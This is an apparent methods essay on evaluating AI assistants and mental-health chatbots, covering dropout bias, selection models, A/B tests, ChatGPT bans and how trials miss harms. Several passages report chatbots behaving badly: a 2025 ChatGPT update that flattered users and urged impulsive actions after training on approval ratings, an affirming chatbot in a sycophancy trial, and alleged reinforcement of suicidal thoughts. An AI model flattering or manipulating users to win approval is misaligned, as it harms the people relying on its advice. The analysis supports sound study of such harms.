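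Liu and colleagues also compared people who used the assistant in different ways. Those who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who did not use it solved 89%. Liu and colleagues note that this comparison is not necessarily causal, so it does not establish that asking for answers lowered scores. The non-users got no help from the AI and still beat the control group by 12 points, so they must have been unusually able or motivated, or lucky, since there were only 37 of them. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but such a check can rule out little.

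The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Among the 168 people who passed one pretest question and the attention check, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%, a gap of 13 points. To test for bias, the researchers removed the two lowest-scoring people from the AI group, which left 83 people in each group and a gap of 11 points. Trimming should instead equalize the share of each group that remained, which was 82% in the AI group and 86% in the control group. That would mean removing about four people from the control group. Even if those four had perfect scores, the gap would shrink by less than a point, so the conclusion holds.

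The second and third experiments are good evidence that people do worse immediately after ten or fifteen minutes with an assistant that gives them answers. The control group spent that time practising, so the gap may be due as much to their gains from practice as to any loss in the AI group. The experiments did not test whether the difference lasts until the next day.

### A chatbot in Flemish classrooms

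Classroom trials often can't keep almost everyone until the end, as short online experiments can. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, randomised 2,440 students in 58 Belgian secondary schools to three ways of learning about income tax. One group used the existing course materials. The second had shorter lessons plus a generic chatbot with general knowledge of tax. The third used a chatbot that adapted to each student's answers and that the researchers had tailored to the Flemish curriculum and the Belgian tax code.

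Only 617 students, about a quarter, completed the end-of-module test. The regression results imply completion rates of 23.8% in the control group, 19.3% with the generic chatbot and 33.5% with the tailored one. One passage of the paper swaps the first two figures, and a table of who completed gives higher counts, but the pattern is the same. Overall dropout of 75% far exceeds the What Works Clearinghouse's limits, and would do so even if dropout had been equal across the groups.

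Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte study dropout directly by making test completion their main outcome. They know whether each of the 2,440 students completed the test, so that outcome has no missing data, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. The tailored chatbot raised completion by 9.7 percentage points, and the generic one lowered it by about 5 points. The researchers interpret this as an effect on engagement.

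That is reasonable, but their measure does not distinguish non-use from dropout. It counts a control-group student as disengaged whether they never opened a page or studied the material and then skipped the questionnaire. The tailored chatbot may therefore have made students more willing to learn, or only more willing to finish the questionnaire.

In their main analysis of learning, the researchers assume that every student who skipped the test learned nothing. They find that the tailored chatbot raised scores by 0.036 standard deviations (0.06 in the abstract). They call this estimate a conservative lower bound because they think a lesson is unlikely to reduce what a student knows.

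Assuming that missing students gained nothing can understate the control group's gains, because its missing students may have learned something from their ordinary materials. Trials that count missing people as failures have the same problem. If the missing control students gained about 0.05 standard deviations and the missing chatbot students gained nothing, the whole effect disappears. The method also favors groups in which more students complete the test. If students who completed it gained 0.37 standard deviations in every group, the tailored chatbot would appear 0.036 standard deviations ahead only because more of its students took the test.

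The researchers also report Lee bounds of 0.01 to 0.11 standard deviations for the tailored chatbot, which apply only to the quarter or so of students who would have completed the test in either group. These bounds look too narrow. Making the completion rates equal requires discarding about 29% of the tailored group's scores. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, discarding the best 29% lowers the average by almost half a standard deviation and discarding the worst 29% raises it by as much, so the bounds should be nearly one standard deviation apart rather than a tenth. They could be narrower if most scores are nearly identical or if other recorded traits predict them very well, but a lower bound so close to zero is weak evidence of a gain.

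Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte report in their abstract that completing the tailored module improved students' knowledge two months later by 0.36 standard deviations. They present this as the effect of use, but the calculation includes only the 141 students who answered the later test. All of them had completed their module, so being assigned to the tailored chatbot was the same as completing it. The calculation therefore compares only the students who stayed in each group, and randomisation no longer protects it from bias. Elsewhere in the paper they warn against this comparison, which they say gives nearly 0.4 standard deviations when more credible estimates are close to zero. Their intention-to-treat estimate for the later test is −0.026, with a margin of error wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

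## Usage records, ratings and repeated surveys

Companies record when people use an AI assistant and how they rate it, and researchers can survey the same users again months later. These data can cover many more people than a trial, for longer and under ordinary conditions. The drawback is that users decide how much to use the assistant and when to stop.

### Ratings that rise as people leave

Suppose 2,000 people start using an assistant in January. Half like it and always rate it 8 out of 10, and the other half are disappointed and always rate it 3. Each month, 10% of the satisfied users and 50% of the disappointed ones stop using it. The company asks everyone who still uses it for a rating.

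| Month | Satisfied users | Disappointed users | All users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.5 |
| February | 900 | 500 | 1,400 | 6.2 |
| March | 810 | 250 | 1,060 | 6.8 |
| April | 729 | 125 | 854 | 7.3 |

The average rises by almost 2 points in three months, although nobody has changed their mind and 57% of the users have left. On a chart, the product would appear to be steadily improving.

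The company can avoid this error by comparing the same people's ratings over time. The 854 people who remained in April had already given an average rating of 7.3 in January. But this comparison doesn't help if people leave because their opinion has changed. If a satisfied user gets a terrible answer and quits before the next survey, her new opinion is never recorded.

Ratings can mislead even when everyone gives one. The developers who believed that AI had sped them up would presumably have rated it highly. In the Alibaba trial, customers gave higher ratings when agents had the AI assistant, but Ni and colleagues found no significant change in how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among agents rated in the top fifth before the trial, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. For customers who want a refund, repeat contacts are a better measure than ratings.

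### Heavy use, distress and retention

Heavy users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier in the study by Fang and colleagues, but critics pointed out that loneliness may lead to heavy use rather than result from it. A third factor, such as unemployment, could also produce the link by giving people more free time and making them lonelier.

Even the direction of the link between use and well-being varies. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, simulated partners and other personas. People who used it more intensively reported higher well-being, but those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, so loneliness probably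 explains part of the second finding, though a single survey can't show how much.

Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, is an equally poor guide to benefit. Suppose two assistants for insomnia have 100 users each. The first cures 60 in a month, who then stop using it because they no longer need it. The second cures 10, and the other 90 keep using it. Retention is 40% for the first and 90% for the second, so the worse product looks more than twice as good. In the Mindsurf trial in Mexico, most of the benefit remained after six months, when only 10% of the women were using the app.

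People also abandon products that don't work, and usage figures look the same whether a person left cured or disappointed. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, cites an experiment in which the search engine Bing deliberately gave some users worse results. These users first put more effort into rewording their searches, and only gradually started coming back less often. Anyone counting searches in the first weeks could have taken the extra searches as a sign of enthusiasm when users were in fact frustrated.

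### The same people a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and invited them to a second survey about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) came back, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The main analysis included these 108 people and counted their chatbot use as zero, so people who had quit chatbots were not treated as having dropped out of the study.

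The dropout is less worrying than the 37.1% response rate makes it look. The researchers had recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active there. They account for about 704 of the 743 missing people. Of the people the researchers could still reach, about 92% answered. Leaving Prolific may have little to do with chatbots, though some people may leave because a new job has improved their life.

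Those who came back still differed from the rest. They had used Character.AI less intensively at the first survey and had lower well-being. Average well-being on a seven-point scale was about 4.8 in the first survey and 4.4 in the second. A rough calculation suggests that more than half of this fall is due to who returned. Happier people were more likely to leave, the reverse of the pattern in the satisfaction table.

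To deal with dropout, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, a method named after the economist James Heckman. Unlike multiple imputation, it is meant for data that are missing not at random. It has two steps:

1. Estimate each person's chance of returning from what they reported in the first survey and from their record on Prolific.
2. Estimate the outcome among those who returned, with an extra term for how surprising it is that each of them did.

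The extra term, called the inverse Mills ratio (λ), is about 1.5 for someone who returned despite a 16% chance of doing so, and about 0.3 for someone with an 84% chance. People who return against the odds probably have some unrecorded reason to do so, such as a strong interest in the topic. The model then assumes

average outcome among those who return = prediction from recorded traits + *ρσ*λ

Here *σ* is the spread of the outcome around the prediction, and *ρ* is the correlation between the unrecorded reasons for returning and the unrecorded influences on the outcome. If *ρ* is zero, dropout depends only on recorded traits and needs no correction. The researchers estimated *ρ* at about 0.3 to 0.4 for chatbot use at the second survey, so people with unrecorded reasons to return also tended to use chatbots more than their first answers would predict.

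A selection model replaces the assumption that data are missing at random with others that are just as hard to check. Unrecorded influences must follow a particular form of bell curve. The researchers also need a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection to the outcome. Without it, the model can hardly distinguish selection from a real difference between people.

The best candidate in this study is the number of tasks a person had completed successfully on Prolific. It was the strongest predictor of returning, and an increase of one standard deviation doubled the odds. But people who do hundreds of paid online tasks may be short of money or spend most of the day at home, and either could affect their well-being and how often they meet other people. The correction would then treat a real difference in their lives as an effect of dropout. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge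 that the method cannot remove bias from unobserved factors.

The study's main finding is that people who used chatbots more intensively, shared more personal information with them or described them as companions had lower well-being at the second survey, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the first. These people also spent less time with others in person. The researchers interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human contact.

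A Heckman correction adjusts for who answered the second survey, but people still chose how much to chat, so even a perfect correction would not make this a randomised comparison. As with the breakups in the ChatGPT example, a move to a new city could leave someone with fewer friends, lower well-being and more reason to chat, which is the same pattern that displacement predicts.

The timing of the surveys doesn't settle whether chatting lowers well-being either. How much people chatted at the first survey had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. The link was indirect, through chatting at the second survey, which the researchers measured at the same time as well-being and human contact. This indirect link was also tiny, with well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of chatting at the first survey.

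Nobody measured chatbot use between the surveys, so Zhang and colleagues simulated it by mixing each person's first and second answers. The link between chatbot use and well-being stayed negative in every version, but it weakened as the first answer got more weight. That could happen if people chat more when they feel bad, or if the harm from chatting fades quickly. Frequent surveys over the year would help establish whether the chatting or the bad feelings came first.

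### What a before-and-after gain can mean

Studies of mental health chatbots often survey users when they sign up and again a few weeks later. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, did this with Clare, a chatbot people can text or phone. Of 348 people who actively used it, only 53 (15.2%) met the criteria for the four-week analysis and 21 (6.0%) for the eight-week one. To be included, participants had to keep using Clare and answer the questionnaires, so the published figures don't show how many people stopped using it but would have answered.

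After four weeks, stress had fallen by an average of 1.13 points on a scale from 0 to 20 among the 52 people with complete answers. If the other 296 active users had become an average of 0.2 points more stressed, the average change across all 348 would have been about zero. Loneliness rose slightly among those who stayed.

The 21 people in the eight-week group improved by only 0.6 points on average, from a stress score of 8.76 to 8.14. Comparing their final score with the four-week group's starting average of 10.47 would exaggerate the improvement to 2.3 points, because the more stressed people had left. Schäfer and colleagues also found that people with more distress and loneliness at the start used Clare less.

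Of the 21 people who stayed for eight weeks, 18 said they would recommend Clare, which is 86% of those asked but only 5% of the people who had actively used it. The published table of who stayed is also unreliable. It lists 13 people from outside the three main countries at four weeks, although the larger group they came from included only 10 such people. Schäfer and colleagues state that the changes cannot be attributed to Clare, because the study had no control group and dropout was substantial and not random.

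Paying participants can prevent most dropout. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) paid 125 people $50 a week to use a chatbot for at least an hour, plus more for surveys and interviews. After two weeks, 95% were still in the study, and depression and anxiety scores had each fallen by 0.32 standard deviations.

Too few people dropped out to explain that fall, but there was no control group. Everyone had to report symptoms to join, and the analysis of each symptom included only people whose starting score was at least mild. Regression to the mean would therefore lower the average score even if the chatbot had no effect. It would also produce the largest falls among people with the worst starting scores, which is what the researchers found. They work for the company that developed the chatbot and describe the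 results as exploratory.

### Company tests with a held-back group

A company can run much stronger studies on its own users, because it controls which version each person gets. In an A/B test, it randomly gives some users a new version and keeps others on the old one. It can also keep a random group, called a held-back group, on the old version for months after everyone else has changed. Both designs are randomised experiments. The company can also see from its records whether each person came back, so that outcome is never missing.

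Bias returns if analysts look only at people who come back. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 users to each version. In each group, 500 find the assistant helpful and rate it 8, and the other 500 don't and rate it 4. The new version changes none of these opinions, but it has an irritating feature that drives away users who don't find the assistant helpful.

| | Helped users who return | Other users who return | Average rating among returning users |
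|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 500 | 400 | 6.2 |
| New version | 500 | 200 | 6.9 |

The new version's only effect was that 200 more users left, yet it appears to raise satisfaction by more than half a point. The random assignment was sound, but the analysis included only users who stayed, and the new version affected who stayed. Counting everyone assigned would at least show that 70% of users return with the new version and 90% with the old.

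Short tests overrepresent frequent users, a problem Sigerson and colleagues call activity bias. They cite evidence from 13 organisations that most experiments run for two weeks or less. People who visit every day are much more likely to take part in such a test than people who visit once a month.

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how the results of a short test can differ from a change's long-run effect. In one simulation, a change greatly improves recommendations for users who tend to leave quickly and makes them slightly worse for the larger, more loyal group. The model's figures imply that the share of users who leave in the first period falls from 14.1% to 13.6%, so the test looks like a success. They also imply that the number of users rises for two periods and then declines, falling below its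 old level by about the seventh and settling about 3.5% lower. The gains come quickly because many users in the first group were about to leave, while losses among loyal users take longer to build up.

It is hard to say how common such reversals are. The experts at the workshop thought they were rare, except after changes to the quality of content. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks agreed with the decision after two months 95% of the time. But when Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, those users were more active than others after a month and less active after two years. An assistant that becomes more entertaining and less accurate seems closer to the Facebook case than to most of Netflix's tests.

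All these tests measure whether people come back, which is what companies care about, but even in a long test this can be a misleading measure of benefit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it days later.

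The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI uses the same kind of ratings to judge its A/B tests. A model trained to win approval will naturally do well on those tests. OpenAI would have needed to measure an outcome that the training did not target, such as whether people later regretted acting on the advice.

If a held-back group keeps the old version of a chatbot, it is an active control. The comparison then measures only the difference between the two versions, and both could be doing harm. If the company keeps adding features for everyone else, a comparison after a year measures the combined effect of all the changes.

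### Staged roll-outs

A company that can't withhold an assistant from anyone for long can still introduce it to some teams before others. Suppose two offices each handle 100 customer requests a week. The assistant lets an office handle 10 more requests a week in the first quarter of use and 20 more in the second, as staff learn to use it.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
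| Office A, assistant from quarter 2 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Office B, assistant from quarter 3 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

In quarter 2, office A improves by 10 and office B does not improve, so the estimated effect is 10, which is correct. In quarter 3, office B gets the assistant and improves by 10, but office A improves by another 10, so an analyst who uses office A as the comparison would conclude that the assistant did nothing. Only offices that don't have the assistant yet are a fair comparison.

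The order in which offices start matters too. If managers start with the most enthusiastic office, that office might have improved anyway. Drawing lots for the order solves this if there are enough offices. With only two, any local event, such as an experienced manager leaving, could produce the whole difference.

ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once, so researchers had no group with later access to use as a comparison. Some instead compare settings where it mattered more with settings where it mattered less. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where students could more easily let AI do their work with courses where this was harder, before and after autumn 2022. This assumes that grades in the two kinds of courses would otherwise have moved in parallel. The paper also notes that the technology, students'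 habits and teachers' rules have all changed since then, so differences in later years partly reflect how teachers responded.

### Bans and outages

Users sometimes lose access to an assistant for reasons unrelated to their interest in it or satisfaction with it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a ban on ChatGPT because of privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked access there for four weeks.

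Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used the ban to study 88,022 people in Italy, France and Portugal who were active on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They counted each person's public contributions every week and calculated

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in France and Portugal

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of factors common to all three countries, such as the spring holidays, if they affect each country equally. To interpret the result as an effect of the ban, the researchers must assume that without the ban, output in Italy would have changed in proportion to output in the other two countries. This assumption is called parallel trends. The researchers also matched Italian developers with similar ones abroad.

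Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%, and returned to its previous level afterwards. Bonabi and colleagues checked the assumption against the eight weeks before the ban and found no significant differences in trend between the countries. But seven and eight weeks before, Italy's relative output was 6% to 7% higher than in the last week before the ban. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is as large as the effect, so the check could easily have missed a drift big enough to matter. The recovery after the ban is better evidence that the ban caused the fall, since a steady drift would have continued.

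Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, also studied Italy's ChatGPT ban but reached a different conclusion from Bonabi and colleagues, who found that newcomers lost the most, with a fall of 15.2%. They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Less experienced Italian developers became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days without ChatGPT. More experienced developers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, but their overall output did not change systematically.

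Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show the effect, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they already estimate a fall of 7.9% in the first week of the ban. Another difference is that Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each developer did in a week. Without ChatGPT, a beginner might work on more days and still finish less. The choice of comparison countries may matter as well.

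Some Italians also got around the ban with a VPN, software that makes a computer appear to be in another country. This makes the effect of losing ChatGPT look smaller than it was. Bonabi and colleagues checked by analysing only the first week, when they expected few people to have a VPN, and found similar results. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians turned to such tools fairly quickly, so the first week may have been affected too.

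Both studies estimate the effect of access, so the effect of use was probably larger. They also measure what happens when people lose a tool they are used to. A developer who has relied on ChatGPT for months may work more slowly without it than if she had never had it, in which case an estimate based on a ban would overstate how much it had helped her.

Outages are much shorter than bans but happen more often. *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the Shanghai university SUFE, describes a study of eight major ChatGPT outages during US stock market hours between February and August 2023. They lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. According to SMU, the researchers' university in Singapore, trading volume was roughly 10% below average during the outages.

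The identifying assumption is that trading would have been normal without the outages. The researchers argue that this is likely, since the outages came on different days and at different times. They also checked news reports to make sure that no other services had failed at the same time. However, ChatGPT may fail when many people use it at once, for instance because of important news. Trading would normally be busier then, so the true drop would be larger than 10%.

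The study is good evidence that some investors relied on ChatGPT in 2023, but not that it made them better off. Investors who trade less during a two-hour outage may miss a good trade or avoid a bad one, and many can wait until the service returns.

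## Why harm is harder to detect than benefit

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far to avoid claiming a benefit that isn't there. Because these methods err towards finding no effect, they also make it easy to overlook a harm.

| Habit | Effect on a claim of benefit | Effect on a claim of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Counting everyone assigned, including non-users | The benefit looks smaller | The harm looks smaller |
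| Calling a difference real only if it is statistically significant | Few false benefits | Real harms in small trials pass as "no difference" |
| Demanding stronger evidence when testing many outcomes | Fewer lucky findings | More missed harms |
| Giving people who left the study their starting score | They show no benefit | They show no harm, even if they left because they got worse |

Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a certain harm when the researchers test one outcome. If they test ten outcomes and require a p-value below 0.005 for each instead of 0.05, the chance falls to about 50%. The ChatMind trial used one-tailed tests for improvement, so no rise in depression, however large, could have been statistically significant.

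A more careful way to judge safety is to look at the harmful end of the confidence interval, the largest harm that still fits the data reasonably well. In most trials of assistants, this upper limit on harm is large.

### Harm to a few heavy users

Suppose 10% of the people assigned to an assistant use it heavily, and heavy use lowers their well-being by 0.5 standard deviations. The other 90% hardly open it and are unaffected. The intention-to-treat effect is a decline of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations, which most readers would take for no effect. Such low use is realistic, since only 10% of the women in the Mindsurf trial were still using the app after six months.

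A common rule gives the number of people a trial needs to detect an effect of *d* standard deviations:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Because *d* is squared, diluting the effect greatly increases the sample size the trial needs.

| Share of the group harmed by 0.5 standard deviations | Average harm | People needed per group |
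|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 256 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 25,600 |

A trial needs 178 people per group to detect an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly what the Mindsurf trial found. A trial of that size would have only about a 7% chance of detecting the harm to the heavy users.

Dividing the average effect by the share of heavy users, as in the formula for the effect of use, restores the 0.5 but doesn't make the harm easier to detect, because it also multiplies the margin of error by ten. With 178 people per group, the estimate for heavy users would be 0.5 standard deviations of harm, give or take 2. If researchers could recruit only future heavy users, 64 per group would be enough, but they rarely know in advance who those people are.

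Adjusting for starting scores cuts the number of participants needed by about half, to some 3,300 per group, if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7. Companies with millions of users could easily reach that number, but their tests mostly record whether people come back.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to this precision than most. They found no difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold chatbots, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, and non-use was a minor problem because the daily chats were compulsory. Even so, the trial can't quite rule out that warmth worsened emotional health by 0.5 standard deviations in one user in ten and had no effect on the rest.

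### Averages that improve while some people get worse

A benefit to most users can also hide harm to a few. If 80 of 100 users improve by 0.3 standard deviations, 10 don't change and 10 get worse by 0.5, the average improves by 0.19. Counting the people above a threshold has the same problem. In the Mindsurf trial, the share of answers indicating at least moderate depression was 12 percentage points lower with the app than without it. The app could have moved 12 women in 100 out of this range, or moved 17 out and 5 in.

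Researchers can count how many individuals got clearly worse. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) pooled 13 groups that used mental health apps and found that 6.7% of people deteriorated. The odds of deterioration were 0.79 times those in the control groups, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.01. On balance, the apps were therefore more likely to prevent deterioration than to cause it, at least among people whose outcomes researchers knew.

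At an odds ratio of 0.79, a deterioration rate of 6.7% with an app corresponds to about 8.3% without one. Suppose 23% of the app group leave the study, as in the smartphone trials described earlier, and control participants who leave deteriorate as often as those who stay. The app's apparent advantage would disappear if about 14% of the missing app users had got worse, about twice the rate among those who answered. That is quite possible if people abandon apps that make them feel bad.

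Interpreting a deterioration rate also requires an untreated group, which the UK advice trial lacked.

### When a trial records no serious events

Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes are so rare that most trials see none. If the true risk of an event is *p*, the chance that none occurs among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing is approximately

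upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if 106 people use a chatbot (the number who used Therabot in its trial) and none has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 106, or about 2.8%. The rate is probably much lower, but if a service with 100,000 users had that rate, about 2,800 of them would have a serious event. A harm that affects one user in 1,000 would go unseen in about nine out of ten trials of this size.

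*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many people they studied, and for how long. If the monitoring would catch only half of all serious events, the upper limit on their rate for 106 people doubles to about 5.7%.

If a few events occur, the researchers still have to find out whether the assistant caused them. A trial would need about 2,300 people per group to detect an increase in the rate of an event from 1% to 2%.

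### What chatbot trials record

Many trials include no systematic monitoring for harm. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, by Sohn, Ha and colleagues, covers 39 randomised trials of chatbots that measured depression or anxiety. In 23 of them, the researchers reported neither systematic safety monitoring nor data on adverse events, meaning harmful things that happen to participants during a study. Similarly, only 12 of the 37 studies of digital self-help for young people in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* described how the researchers assessed adverse events.

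Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots. Only two of the studies had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. These chatbots might seem to need closer monitoring, because their developers can't know in advance what they will write.

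Without an agreed definition of an adverse event, the same trial can be described as having adverse events or as having none. Olisaeloka and colleagues count the bad replies that staff corrected in the Therabot trial as adverse events. But *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another therapy chatbot, cites the Therabot trial as having no adverse events, and uses it to support its own reassuring safety record. Both descriptions could be defensible under some definition, but the pilot study's would not alert a reader to a problem.

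Missing reports can also look like evidence of safety when someone summarises a whole field. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found that no study had reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot. It also found that adverse-event reporting was inconsistent and often absent, which makes the first finding much less reassuring.

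*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, one of the two studies with formal monitoring, tested Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers randomised 160 adults to use either a generative AI version or a rule-based version for two weeks. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the trial documented four instances of undesired behaviour and no serious harm. In one instance, a message endorsed being hungover after drinking. With 81 people in the generative group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.7% for serious harm over two weeks. The researchers didn't follow anyone up afterwards, so the trial could not detect harms that develop more slowly, such as dependence.

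Trials also detect a harm only if they measure it at the right moment. In the experiments with fraction problems, the researchers could see the loss of performance only because they took the assistant away.

### People whom trials exclude and people who leave

Researchers often exclude the people most likely to come to harm. Five of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed excluded people with suicidal thoughts. The Therabot trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. These exclusions protect participants, but the safety results then apply only to people at lower risk.

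Suppose 5% of an assistant's real users are vulnerable, and it seriously harms 4% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. A trial that excludes vulnerable people would measure a risk of 0.1%, if it were large enough to detect a risk that small. The risk among all users is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%, about three times as high, and two thirds of the people harmed belong to the group the trial excluded.

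Excluding high-risk people doesn't remove all risk either. In Graupensperger and colleagues' two-week pilot of a wellness chatbot, 8% of the 125 participants triggered at least one automatic safety alert, although the researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts. A clinician reviewed every alert and found none serious enough to require a phone call. The upper limit on the rate of such serious cases is 2.4%, and it again applies only to people at lower risk.

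Some people leave because the product harms them, and the dropout figure may be the only trace of that harm. *Virtual Reality–Based Avatar Intervention for Eating Disorders* reports a study in which ten patients talked with an avatar in virtual reality. Eight completed all seven sessions. One of the other two left after two sessions because the avatar's dialogue had caused distress connected with an earlier trauma.

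The researchers recorded this as an adverse event and interviewed the person afterwards. If they had used only a final questionnaire, they would have had a missing answer and no explanation for it. One case in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but researchers can use it to decide what to look for in a larger trial.

### A trial that looked for harm

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether a sycophantic chatbot, one that readily affirms whatever its users think, changes how they feel about other people. They randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to four groups for three weeks. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with GPT-4o, which was set up to affirm the user's views in one group, stay neutral in another and challenge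 the user's views in the third. The fourth group only answered surveys at the start and end. Many topics involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most damage there.

People who used the affirming chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used the neutral one. A company that collected only ratings would conclude that the affirming chatbot was the better product. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one.

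People with the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their social life outside the study than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the AI, but the gap between the two preferences was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral chatbot, or 0.19 standard deviations. They didn't spend less time with other people, and emotional well-being did not differ between the three kinds of chatbot.

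A fall of 0.19 points in social satisfaction could mean that everyone became slightly less satisfied, or that one person in ten became almost 2 points less satisfied. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the main effects were larger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, and found no evidence that they were. Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so the fall in satisfaction needs replication more than the shift in advice-seeking does.

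With about 350 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 standard deviations or more, so both findings are near its detection limit. Its null results are therefore weak evidence of no effect. For example, people with the affirming chatbot felt slightly less understood by other humans (0.08 standard deviations, p = 0.295). The implied 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.23 to 0.07, which includes a harm as large as the one to social satisfaction.

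Ibrahim and colleagues report that 84.3% of people in the AI groups completed the study, compared with 90% of those without AI. They found no significant difference in dropout (chi-squared 2.05, p = 0.36). The p-value for a given chi-squared value depends on how many groups are compared, and 2.05 gives p = 0.36 for three groups but 0.56 for four. The researchers therefore seem to have compared only the three AI groups and left out the group without AI.

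Including the group without AI changes the answer. If the four groups were equally large, about 165 of 1,050 people with AI and 35 of 350 people without it did not complete the study. Comparing these two rates gives a chi-squared of about 7 and a p-value of about 0.008, while a test of all four groups would give a p-value of about 0.03.

The completion rates also measure different things, because people in the AI groups had to finish all 12 sessions to count as completers, while the others only had to answer two surveys. Someone in an AI group who skipped one session but answered the final survey would apparently count as lost, so some of the gap may come from skipped sessions rather than people leaving the study.

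The difference in dropout affects any comparison with the group without AI. It doesn't undermine the comparison between the affirming and neutral chatbots, since the reported test suggests that the three AI groups lost similar shares of people. The gap of 5.7 points is just within the What Works Clearinghouse's cautious limits for this level of overall dropout, so the bias is probably below 0.05 standard deviations. A bias of 0.05 is tolerable when the effect is 0.2, but it is as large as the entire diluted harm in the earlier example.

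### Lawsuits and case reports

Much of the evidence for the gravest alleged harms comes from outside trials. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles. It also describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots reinforced the suicidal thoughts of users who later died, and reports of people whose delusions appeared or got worse while they were using a chatbot.

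A single case can show that a harm is possible. A complete transcript can prove that a chatbot encouraged a real person to hurt themselves, which is enough to refute a claim that the product never does this. If the person acted soon afterwards and repeated the chatbot's words, it is plausible that the conversation contributed. Most studies of chatbots as mental health support can't show such a link. Of the 29 that Diel and colleagues found, 18 tested chatbots on invented prompts or fixed test questions, which can reveal bad replies but not how those replies affect people.

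Individual cases usually can't establish that the chatbot caused the harm, because people in distress also seek out chatbots. Diel and colleagues cite a study that assessed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress. With so many distressed users, some will reach a crisis soon after a conversation, whether or not the conversation contributed to it.

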